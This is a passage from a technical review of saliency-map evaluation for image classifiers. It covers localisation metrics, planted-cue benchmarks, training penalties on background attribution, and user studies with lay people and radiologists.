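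Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found this effect on PASCAL VOC, where the annotated objects filled an average of 44 per cent of the image. Their method had a median of 78.3 per cent of its score inside the box, compared with 64.5 per cent for Grad-CAM++. But its IoU was only 26.1 per cent, against 42.8 per cent for the more diffuse Grad-CAM++ maps. For objects that filled less than a tenth of the image, their method had the highest IoU of all the methods tested. Larger objects also make the pointing game easier. A random point would succeed about 44 per cent of the time on these photographs and about 3 per cent of the time on their brain scans.

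A more basic problem is that localisation scores assume the classifier uses the object. If it relies on context instead, such as the road under a car, a faithful map scores badly. A method that always outlines the largest object scores well even though it ignores the network.

The brain scans may include faithful maps that score badly. Gliomas and meningiomas, two types of tumour, were similar in area, but the share of attribution inside the tumour was a median of 4.20 times the chance level for meningiomas and 1.73 times for gliomas. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues point out that meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause changes outside the outline. The classifier may use those changes, in which case the lower score would be a fault of the test. They didn't alter the surrounding tissue to check this.

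Localisation scores are easier to interpret after a swap or noise test. If a network's prediction stays the same on any background but changes when the object changes, a map that highlights the background is probably wrong.

### When the method assumes that the background is irrelevant

In *Signature Activation*, Tello Ayala, Fahed and colleagues (2023) present an attribution method that itself separates the object from the background. They designed it for coronary angiograms, X-ray images in which dye makes the heart's arteries stand out against a grey background.

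The method treats an image as the sum of a foreground that covers few pixels and a background made of few wave patterns. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of such patterns, each with its own strength. With 64 patterns, a smooth sky might need only two, with strengths of 100, while a small bird adds about 1 or −1 to all 64. Keeping only the signs reduces the sky's two strengths to 1, the same size as the other 62, which come from the bird. Converting the signs back to an image gives a bright spot at the bird and little else.

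Signature Activation does this to each of the S channels Aₛ in the last convolutional layer:

map = smoothed version of (1/S) Σ [inverse DCT(sign(DCT(Aₛ)))]²,

where the squares apply to each grid cell separately. It needs no gradient and produces one map for all classes together.

Tello Ayala and colleagues turned the maps of a ConvNeXt network into boxes on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and counted a box as wrong if its IoU with the true box was 0.5 or less. The error rate was 64.1 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for Eigen-CAM, which also ignores the class, and 92.4 per cent for Grad-CAM. A cardiologist inspected maps of 790 angiograms. The maps highlighted the whole artery, and their highest scores tended to coincide with the lesion. Both results are evidence only that the maps are plausible, because neither test checks whether the network uses the highlighted areas.

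The assumption fails when there is no clear object, as Tello Ayala and colleagues acknowledge. It should also fail when the object fills the frame, or when the background has a complex texture, such as leaves, that takes many wave patterns to describe. The theorem behind the method applies only when the background needs no more than a sixth of the patterns.

The method is also a poor way to find out whether a classifier uses the background. If a channel responds to a broad, smooth area of snow, the transform suppresses it, however much that channel contributes to "husky". A source tag would be more likely to remain because it is small and sharp. The formula also leaves out the weights that connect the last convolutional layer to the classes. Two networks with the same feature maps would get the same saliency map even if one relied on the snow channels and the other gave them a weight of zero.

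### Penalising attribution outside the object

If a map shows a network using the background, one response is to train the network until the map highlights the object instead. This can change the map without changing what the network uses. For example, some older methods penalise the gradient outside the object. A network could avoid this penalty if its response to the background levelled off, because the gradient there would be zero even though the background still contributed to the score.

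In *Where Not to Learn*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use a penalty that is harder to satisfy in this way. They rank regions with a simplified version of LIMA, a greedy search, keeping only its combined sufficiency and necessity objective, F. The training images come with object masks. If the top-ranked region lies outside the object, they add its F to the loss. For each later region outside the object, they add the gain in F if it is positive. Training then lowers the target score when only the background region is visible and raises it when that region is hidden. So the penalty acts on the network's responses to masked images, which a gradient penalty doesn't do.

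The penalty can still leave some reliance on the background. In the husky photograph, the search picks the head first and the body second. Together they score 0.9, which is above the stopping threshold of 0.8, so the search ends before it picks the snow. No penalty applies, even though the snow alone gives "husky" a score of 0.3.

Chen and colleagues trained three networks on each of two datasets. The clearest change was in a ResNet-101 on Saliency-Bench, a collection of photographs with object masks. Its accuracy rose from 41.2 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning to 55.9 per cent with their training, and its success in the pointing game, using LIMA maps, rose from 45.3 to 56.0 per cent. Pointing-game success also rose with methods not used in the training, from 40.3 to 46.0 per cent with RISE and from 37.9 to 48.9 per cent with Grad-CAM. The maps of the other networks changed less, and one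 of the six comparisons with these independent methods was slightly worse.

The attribution penalty may not have caused the gain in accuracy. Chen and colleagues also trained networks with the same object masks but no attribution, either removing backgrounds at random or pasting objects onto other backgrounds, as in *Noise or Signal*. On Saliency-Bench, these ResNet-101s reached 56.3 and 55.9 per cent, as good as the network trained with the penalty. On ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object masks, training with the penalty scored about 2.5 points higher than the better alternative for a vision transformer and 2.4 higher for ResNet-101, but 0.8 lower for CLIP.

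Chen and colleagues caution that a better match between map and mask does not prove that a network relies less on the background. The improvement in the RISE maps is some evidence of a real change, because RISE measures how the network responds when parts of the image are hidden. But the accuracy comparison with the alternatives used ordinary validation photographs, where the background usually still fits the object, so relying on it does not reduce accuracy.

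*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* raises the same concern about training a network so that its maps for an image and its flipped copy agree, since Grad-CAM maps can match while the network uses different evidence. It also reports accuracy on transformed images, which rose by 0.55 points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for a ConvNeXt network. These gains are small, but they show a change in the predictions and not only in the maps. The equivalent measurement for a penalty on background attribution is the background gap before and after training. If the network relies less on backgrounds, it should lose less accuracy when an object moves from a background of its own class to a random one.

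## Tests with planted cues

Researchers can't be sure which features of a natural photograph a network uses, so they can't mark a saliency map right or wrong. They can instead plant a feature in the training data, confirm that the network depends on it, and test whether attribution methods find it. The red marker used to study contextual distractors was one such cue. Confirming that the network depends on the cue is essential, because a network may not use a cue that predicts the label perfectly if something else in the picture predicts it too.

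### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images for every pairing of ten objects with ten scenes, so the object gives no information about the scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the test images. The table shows accuracy in per cent; guessing would give 10.

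| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Object on grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |
| Scene without object | 9.7 | 95.5 |

The object matters far more to the first network than to the second, so a good method should score the object's pixels higher for the first. Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks, while guided backpropagation produced similar maps for both.

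Yang and Kim also varied how useful the object was by training scene networks on images in which a dog appeared in anywhere from one to all ten classes. When the dog appeared only in bamboo forests, removing it cut accuracy on that class from 97 to 78 per cent. When it appeared in all ten classes, removing it cut accuracy only from 95 to 93 per cent. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this trend closely, while those of the other saliency methods changed much less.

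In a further test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed any of a network's logits, although the dog remained plainly visible. Most methods, except Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, still scored that area much higher with the dog than without it in over 80 per cent of images. This test is less conclusive than the first because it kept only positive attributions. If one part of the dog raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3, the dog has no net effect, but a faithful map showing only positive attributions would still highlight the first part.

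### Labels that only the cue can predict

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, set a stricter standard for showing that a network uses a cue. They examined an earlier benchmark in which the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird. A network trained on it did well when shown either the background alone or the animal alone, and this gave no basis for requiring a map to highlight only the background.

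In one test, researchers made the original image useless for the task. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels by coin flip, and planted a cue in every image with a positive label. Without the cue, a classifier's expected accuracy is at most 50 per cent. On 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95 per cent by luck is less than one in 10⁴⁰, so a network that reaches it must be using the cue.

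The measure is the share of the map's total absolute score that falls in the area where the cue can appear:

Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in the area / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels.

The area that counts as correct includes every place where the cue could have appeared, because a network can also use the cue's absence as evidence. If only positive images have a watermark along the top edge, a network can label an image negative because that edge is empty, and a map that highlights the empty edge is then correct.

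Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks, each on images with one of five planted cues: a watermark, blurred edges, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. They analysed the 70 per cent of networks that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. Nearly all of each method's attribution score should have fallen in the area containing the cue, but no method achieved this consistently. GradientSHAP did best, placing on average 69 per cent of its score in that area when it filled 40 per cent of the image. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there.

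The methods often found a watermark more easily than the absence of one. GradientSHAP also did better on larger, more visible watermarks, which a person would be more likely to notice without help. As the networks improved during training, they must have relied increasingly on the cue, but only GradientSHAP with the watermark showed this increase clearly and consistently.

For some of these cues, even a faithful map may assign the area a share below 1. Zhou and colleagues argue that pixels outside the area can't contribute to the high accuracy, because they carry no information about the label. But such pixels can be suppressor variables. Comparing the centre of a photograph with the rest helps to tell whether the centre has been dimmed, just as the wall helped to judge the brightness of the fruit. This objection applies less to the watermark, which a network can recognise without any comparison.

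### Rules that involve several objects

A network may also combine several parts of an image. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduces a benchmark called SMERF to test this. Each image is a black square of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random positions. The letter can be A, B or missing, and a large box and a small box can each be present or missing, which gives 12 combinations. The researchers label the combinations by a rule, train a small convolutional network, and check that it is almost always right on new images of every combination. Because they can generate images that differ in a single object, they can confirm which objects change the prediction.

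Two of the seven rules are simple, such as "1 if the large box is present". The other five involve several objects. One requires both boxes, and in the other four, one object determines which of the others matters. A method succeeds on a combination if more than half of its total score falls on the relevant objects.

With the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. Scores shifted toward irrelevant objects as more of them appeared, and only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. With the complex rules, only one version of relevance propagation did so, and on only one of the five rules. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object whichever rule the network had learned, so a user couldn't have worked out the rule from its maps.

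Part of this failure comes from how SMERF defines a correct answer. Suppose the letter decides the label when the small box is present (A gives 0, B gives 1), and the large box decides it otherwise. If an image contains the letter B and both boxes, SMERF counts the letter and the small box as relevant and the large box as irrelevant, because removing the large box changes nothing. But the large box on its own raises the output from 0 to 1. If the network gives the same output for the small box without a letter, whether or not the large box is there, the exact Shapley value of the large box is ½. The relevant objects together get the other half, which isn't enough to pass. SMERF marks this correct contribution as an error because it judges relevance only in the complete image. This doesn't explain the failures on the simple rules, where an irrelevant object never affects the output.

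### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) avoids having to choose a fill for removed regions by rendering its images from three-dimensional models. Each bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and each of the 50 species is a different combination of designs for these parts. To remove the beak, the program renders the scene again without it. The network is also trained on birds with missing parts, so such images are not new to it. For these training images, every species that fits the remaining parts counts as correct.

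For each test image, the researchers removed one part at a time and recorded how much the target logit fell. They then ranked the parts by these drops and compared that ranking with the parts' ranking on the saliency map. In the table, 1 means the two rankings matched in every image and 0.5 means they were uncorrelated.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
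| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.76 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers | – | – | 0.74 |

The scores were low on ResNet-50 and better on the transformer, where attention rollout did well even though its map is the same for every class. A second test required the map to change with the class. The researchers chose two wrong species that each shared a different pair of parts with the bird, and checked whether each species' map favoured the parts it shared. On the transformer, relevance propagation was right in 95 per cent of comparisons and Grad-CAM in 48 per cent, about the same as guessing. On VGG16, Grad-CAM was right in 93 per cent.

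The first test measures how necessary each individual part is. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are in use, so a few parts are often enough to identify a species, and removing one of several informative parts may have little effect. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats the parts as if they acted separately. They suggest that low scores may mean either that the methods rank parts badly or that one score per part is too simple to describe the network.

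### Cues that the user does not know about

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which cue to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations would help someone who did not know the cue. They imagine an engineer who has to approve a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-rays.

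One study used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, the researchers planted a cue in the training images of one class. Two of the cues, a small text tag and a pattern of stripes, were easy to see. The third, a blurred background, was hard to notice.

To confirm that a network depended on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had placed in other classes and measured the share that moved to the cue's class. They kept networks for which this share was above 85 per cent, and called a network clean if the share was below 10 per cent for all three cues and every class.

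They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare saliency maps in three ways. The first compares a cue-dependent network's map of an image containing the cue with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. The two should be similar. The second compares a clean network's map with the same ideal map, and a strong similarity here is a false alarm. The third compares the two networks' maps of an image without the cue, to represent an engineer who has only ordinary images. If these maps look alike, she cannot use them to detect that a network depends on the cue. The table shows average similarities for the hand X-rays.

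| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: dependent network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: clean network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: both networks, images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: dependent network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: both networks, images without the blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

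These scores measure similarity, so 0.65 does not mean that the gradient exposes the tag in 65 per cent of images. As a rule of thumb, Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

By that standard, the maps showed the tag moderately well when it was in the image, and they did similarly on the stripes. They mostly missed the blur, even though the researchers knew what to look for. On the other two datasets, no method scored above 0.35 for the blur.

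False alarms are an equally serious problem. The clean networks ignored the tag, but their maps resembled the ideal map almost as much as those of the dependent networks did. For the dog photographs, the clean networks' gradient maps were closer to the ideal, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told whether the network depended on it. Guided backpropagation looks best in the first row of the table, but it also gave the most false alarms, as expected from a method that tends to reproduce sharp edges.

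For images without the cue, the similarities for the first three methods were low, so the two networks' maps did differ. But this would not help the engineer much, because she has no clean network to compare hers with, and a difference alone wouldn't show that a tag is involved.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend using it. Some had been told about possible spurious cues. For networks that relied on such cues, the median rating was 4 without explanations. With SmoothGrad it was 3, whether or not participants had been told, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group with a median of 2 had been told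 about the cues and used TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a class is to a concept the user names, such as "hospital tag".

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), disputes how Adebayo and colleagues measured success. On simple images of shapes, heatmaps of pure noise scored at least 0.965 on all three similarity measures, nearly the same as ideal heatmaps did. Adebayo and colleagues had found a similarity below 0.001 between two images of random noise, so the scores seem to depend heavily on how the maps are prepared.

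Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 clean and 100 cue-dependent networks for each cue, then trained a separate classifier to tell the two kinds apart from a single heatmap. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time for a small square, 83 per cent for a stripe and 72 per cent for noise over the whole image. It was right 84 to 90 per cent of the time even on images without the cue, provided they came from the class in which the cue had been planted.

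The heatmaps therefore contain information about the cue that people often can't see, which is consistent with the user study. But the classifier learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already sorted into clean and dependent for that particular cue. An engineer looking for an unknown cue has no such collection, so this result doesn't solve their problem.

### OSCAR: comparing rankings across networks

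*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, December 2025) presents OSCAR, which also compares networks, but over a whole dataset. OSCAR looks for shortcuts linked to an attribute such as sex. It needs two reference networks besides the one under test. One learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the labels, and the other predicts the attribute itself.

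OSCAR divides every saliency map into the same regions, ranks the regions in each image, and takes each region's median rank over the test set. This gives one ranking per network. If the tested network (T) uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble that of the attribute network (A) more than their shared resemblance to the balanced network (B) can explain. The partial correlation measures this:

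ρ = (r_TA − r_TB × r_AB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)],

where each r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. If r_TA is 0.8, r_TB is 0.6 and r_AB is 0.5, then ρ is about 0.72, so most of the resemblance remains.

Achara and colleagues skewed the training data instead of pasting anything into the images. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 portraits in which all but 50 showed either a blond woman or a man with other hair. On balanced test data, the ResNet-50 got only 21 per cent right in its worst group, which confirms that it had learned a shortcut. The other experiments linked sex to fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays and to Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

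With ResNet-50 networks and Grad-CAM maps, the partial correlation was about 0.96 for the portraits, 0.91 for the chest X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the portraits. OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most. For the portraits, these included the lower face. Achara and colleagues report similar behaviour for a vision transformer with AttnLRP.

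The best evidence that OSCAR finds the right regions comes from using its maps to weaken the suspect regions inside the network and strengthen those linked to the task. For the portraits, this raised accuracy in the worst group from 21 to 75 per cent on ResNet-50, while shuffled maps left it at 21 per cent on average. On an Inception network, it rose from 17 to 38 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for shuffled maps. For the chest X-rays, it rose from 26 to 30 per cent on one network and fell from 35 to 33 per cent on the other. Achara and colleagues suggest that the X-ray results were weaker partly because the fluid appears in different places in different patients.

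OSCAR's test probably overstates significance because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions have similar ranks because a ResNet-50's final grid has only 49 cells, while OSCAR divides the enlarged map into square grids of 196 or more regions. The method also requires images that line up, as cropped faces and X-rays roughly do.

OSCAR solves only part of the problem that Adebayo and colleagues posed. The user must still suspect the attribute, have labels for it, and have enough data for a balanced network, but doesn't need to know where the shortcut is or be able to see it. OSCAR would miss an unsuspected hospital tag unless the tag was linked to an attribute someone had chosen to test.

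### Are planted cues too simple?

The planted cues in these experiments, such as a tag or a white box, are much simpler than the features of natural photographs. Yang and Kim accept that a method which does well on BAM may still fail on real images, but argue that one which fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones. *AttributionLab* (2023) similarly defends its synthetic tests as a controlled laboratory check before a method is used.

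Some evidence supports this reply. When Kim and colleagues replaced SMERF's black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the methods' worst results got even worse, including for the simple rules. Hesse and colleagues also tried more realistic backgrounds and textures, and found that their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. They still recommend using natural images as well.

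Failing a test counts against a method only if the test measures what the method is meant to measure. For example, a Shapley value that fails one of SMERF's conditional rules may still be correct. The failures on clean networks are harder to excuse, because a feature that the network ignores should get no credit, whether the method measures sensitivity, contribution or necessity.

Some artificial cues are also hard to find. The blur was as artificial as the tag, but the maps missed it because it was spread out and hard to see. Natural shortcuts can likewise be easy or hard to find. The photographer's caption on the horse pictures was much like the tag, so its discovery is little evidence that the same methods would reveal a difference in scanner or lighting.

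Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before using it to analyse a real network. The test is to train another network on data that force it to use a known feature, then check that the method highlights that feature. The results of Adebayo and colleagues suggest repeating the test on a network trained without the planted feature, because a method that highlights the feature in both networks has failed.

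## Studies with users and clinicians

A map can do well on all the tests described so far without helping the person looking at it. User studies measure directly whether it helps. Researchers give participants a task, show some of them one kind of map and others a different kind or none, and compare their answers. The results depend heavily on the task.

### Finding a bias

In the best-known study, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal's colour or pose.

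Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same images with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned the snow or background rose from 12 to 25.

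This is a large change, but the explanations may not account for all of it. No control group looked at the ten images twice without explanations, and some students may have reconsidered because they were asked the same question again. Every student also saw a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would have lowered trust in a sound one. They might have, because in the planted-cue experiments of Adebayo and colleagues, clean networks' maps often highlighted a tag that the networks ignored. Snow is also an easy cue to find, and 12 students had named it without help.

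### Predicting what the network will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the husky and wolf test with control groups. They also replaced the question about trust with a behavioural test, in which they measured how often people could predict the classifier's output for a new image, since someone who understands a classifier should be able to do this.

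Each participant studied five images with the network's predictions, then guessed its predictions for seven new images, and did this three times. One group saw only images and predictions. Six groups also saw maps while studying, with a different attribution method for each group. An eighth group saw maps of visually striking areas, computed without using the network. Nobody saw a map for the new images, because a map can reveal the prediction without helping anyone understand it.

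The study recruited 1,150 people online, and the three main analyses cover 723 of them, about 30 per group. The first experiment used a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background. The second used leaves from two plant families that are hard to tell apart by shape. The third used ImageNet photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet50 often confuses. In the animal experiments the network was wrong on about half of the images, so a participant who simply identified the animal would score about 50 per cent.

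The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without maps. For huskies and wolves, for example, the Grad-CAM group averaged 82.5 per cent and the group without maps averaged 61.6 per cent, a ratio of 1.34.

| Map shown while studying | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striking areas (ignores the network) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
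| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves, so maps can help people find a background bias even in a comparison with a control group. For the leaves, only the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients had a significant effect. The type of map explained about 9 per cent of the variation in scores in the first experiment and 4 per cent in the second. For the foxes, no method helped, and Grad-CAM, the best for huskies and wolves, had the lowest score.

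Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not which feature of that region matters. If a classifier relies on snow, the location is nearly all the user needs to know. If it relies on a fox's ears, the user still doesn't know whether their length, width or colour matters. In support, Colin and colleagues found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but the correlation rests on only three datasets, which also differed in difficulty and in the network used.

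### Noticing mistakes

A user deciding whether to accept a prediction needs to know whether that prediction is right, not how the network works in general. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, studied this decision with 320 lay people, half of them on ImageNet photographs and half on pictures of dog breeds. Each participant saw an image with a ResNet-34's predicted label and confidence, then accepted or rejected the label.

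One group received no further information. A second group also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, and a third saw one from extremal perturbations. A fourth saw the output of a program that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier. Instead of a heatmap, the fifth group saw the three training images of the predicted class whose network features were closest to those of the image in question. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions.

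| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbations | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people's performance did not differ significantly between the heatmaps, and people did better with the similar images than with either Grad-CAM or the prominent-object map. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbations or the similar images than with confidence scores alone.

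These percentages come from an artificial mix of images in which a third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes caused by tiny adversarial changes to the image. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about 67 per cent of the time, which is better than any group managed on dog breeds. The participants didn't know how often the network was wrong, and they accepted too many of its answers.

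Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated the results for natural images in their usual proportions. They compared people with an automatic rule that accepts a label if the network's confidence is above a threshold. On ImageNet, the rule was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people with confidence scores alone 84.8 per cent, and people with heatmaps up to 88.8 per cent. But the prominent-object map was among the heatmaps that raised accuracy six to eight points above the rule. Much of the benefit of a heatmap may therefore come from pointing people to the main object, which requires no information about the network.

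For natural dog pictures, the rule was right 81.1 per cent of the time and beat every group that saw only confidence scores or a heatmap. Most lay people can recognise a teapot but not a Gordon setter, so participants had little knowledge of their own to add. On the adversarial dog pictures, people who saw any kind of explanation tended to agree with the network's wrong label more often than those who saw only its confidence. This suggests that the explanations contributed to overreliance on the network.

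A smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers gave a similar ranking on ImageNet. The six who saw similar images made 76.7 per cent of their decisions correctly, against 68.0 per cent for the five who saw Grad-CAM. With so few participants, this is only weak evidence that experts also do worse with Grad-CAM than with similar images.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) found an even stronger tendency to accept wrong predictions. They ran 19 online studies of 50 people each, testing heatmaps and networks that compare parts of an image with stored examples. They hid the class names so that participants had to judge by the explanations.

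In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM on photographs of birds, they believed 72.4 per cent of the correct predictions and 67.2 per cent of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 per cent. The maps therefore did little to help participants tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, especially for birds.

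Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias. However, they had no comparison group without explanations, because the class names were hidden and those participants would have had nothing to judge by. The study therefore can't show how much of the belief came from the maps rather than a general tendency to say yes. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that people differ widely in how they use fine-grained scales to rate vague concepts, although it focuses mainly on the example-based networks.

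The second task avoids both problems by asking participants to choose the correct class for an image from four options, each shown with its own map. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. With Grad-CAM, participants chose correctly for 71.2 per cent of the birds that the network had classified correctly, but for only 26.4 per cent of those it had misclassified. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2 and 30.0 per cent. So people can see a difference in Grad-CAM maps for correct predictions, but the maps hardly helped them find the right class when the network was wrong.

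Participants still valued explanations, even though these gave them little help in spotting errors. They wanted a network without explanations to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk ones.

### Do the metrics predict what helps people?

In these experiments, insertion, deletion and localisation scores mostly didn't predict how useful a map is, so the results give little support for using them in place of user studies. Colin and colleagues found that methods with better deletion scores were, if anything, slightly less useful. Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy on individual images with three localisation scores and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. *HIVE* reports no meaningful relationship with localisation either.

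Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, designed an experiment for this comparison. They randomly assigned graduates in information or communication technology to Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME, and analysed answers from 166 of them. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three images with their saliency maps, then estimated how accurate a ResNet50 was on that class and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly. The researchers also scored the maps on seven mathematical metrics, three of which appear in the table.

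| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images (per cent) | 37 | 39 | 40 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Share of the map inside the object's box | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

People did best with Grad-CAM, although its lead over guided backpropagation in predicting single images was not significant. Guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven metrics, including deletion and the share of the map inside the bounding box. Grad-CAM came first on insertion and sparseness (how concise a map is), as it did with users.

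Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes with better metric scores. They did when the metric was deletion, for guided backpropagation and LIME, and when it was the share of the map inside the box, for Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Several other relationships were reversed. With LIME, for instance, better insertion scores went with worse estimates.

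Even the agreements are weak evidence. Each metric has only 12 values per method, one for each class. The statistical model accounts for differences between participants but not for other differences between classes, so a class could have both a good deletion score and good estimates just because its photographs are easy. The researchers also ran 21 such tests, so a few could be significant by chance.

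The study also had no group without maps, so it is unclear whether any of the maps helped. A ResNet50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet validation images correctly. If the images in this study were typical, a participant who always answered "correct" would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time, less often than participants given any of the maps. Grad-CAM also had an advantage in presentation, because its colours were laid over a clearly visible photograph, while the guided backpropagation map had no photograph behind it.

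Metrics may measure faithfulness well even if their scores don't closely match how useful the maps are to people. A faithful map may be too speckled to read, or it may correctly highlight a fox's ears without showing what about them matters. But a good deletion score is no reason to expect a map to help its users.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

In medicine, researchers often judge heatmaps by whether they mark the place a specialist would mark. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) measured this for Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation and occlusion on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. The maps explained the combined predictions of groups of 30 networks.

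Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images to provide the reference answers. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the reference became the human benchmark. The benchmark is important because specialists also disagree. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding they agreed on most, the average IoU between the two groups was only 0.72. The researchers also compared hit rates in the pointing game, for which the benchmark radiologists marked a single point for each finding.

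Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network generally did best, but it did worse than the radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the paper, its IoU was on average 26.6 per cent below theirs and its hit rate 29.4 per cent below. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent for IoU and 65.9 per cent for hit rate. Grad-CAM had a significantly higher IoU than the radiologists for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung).

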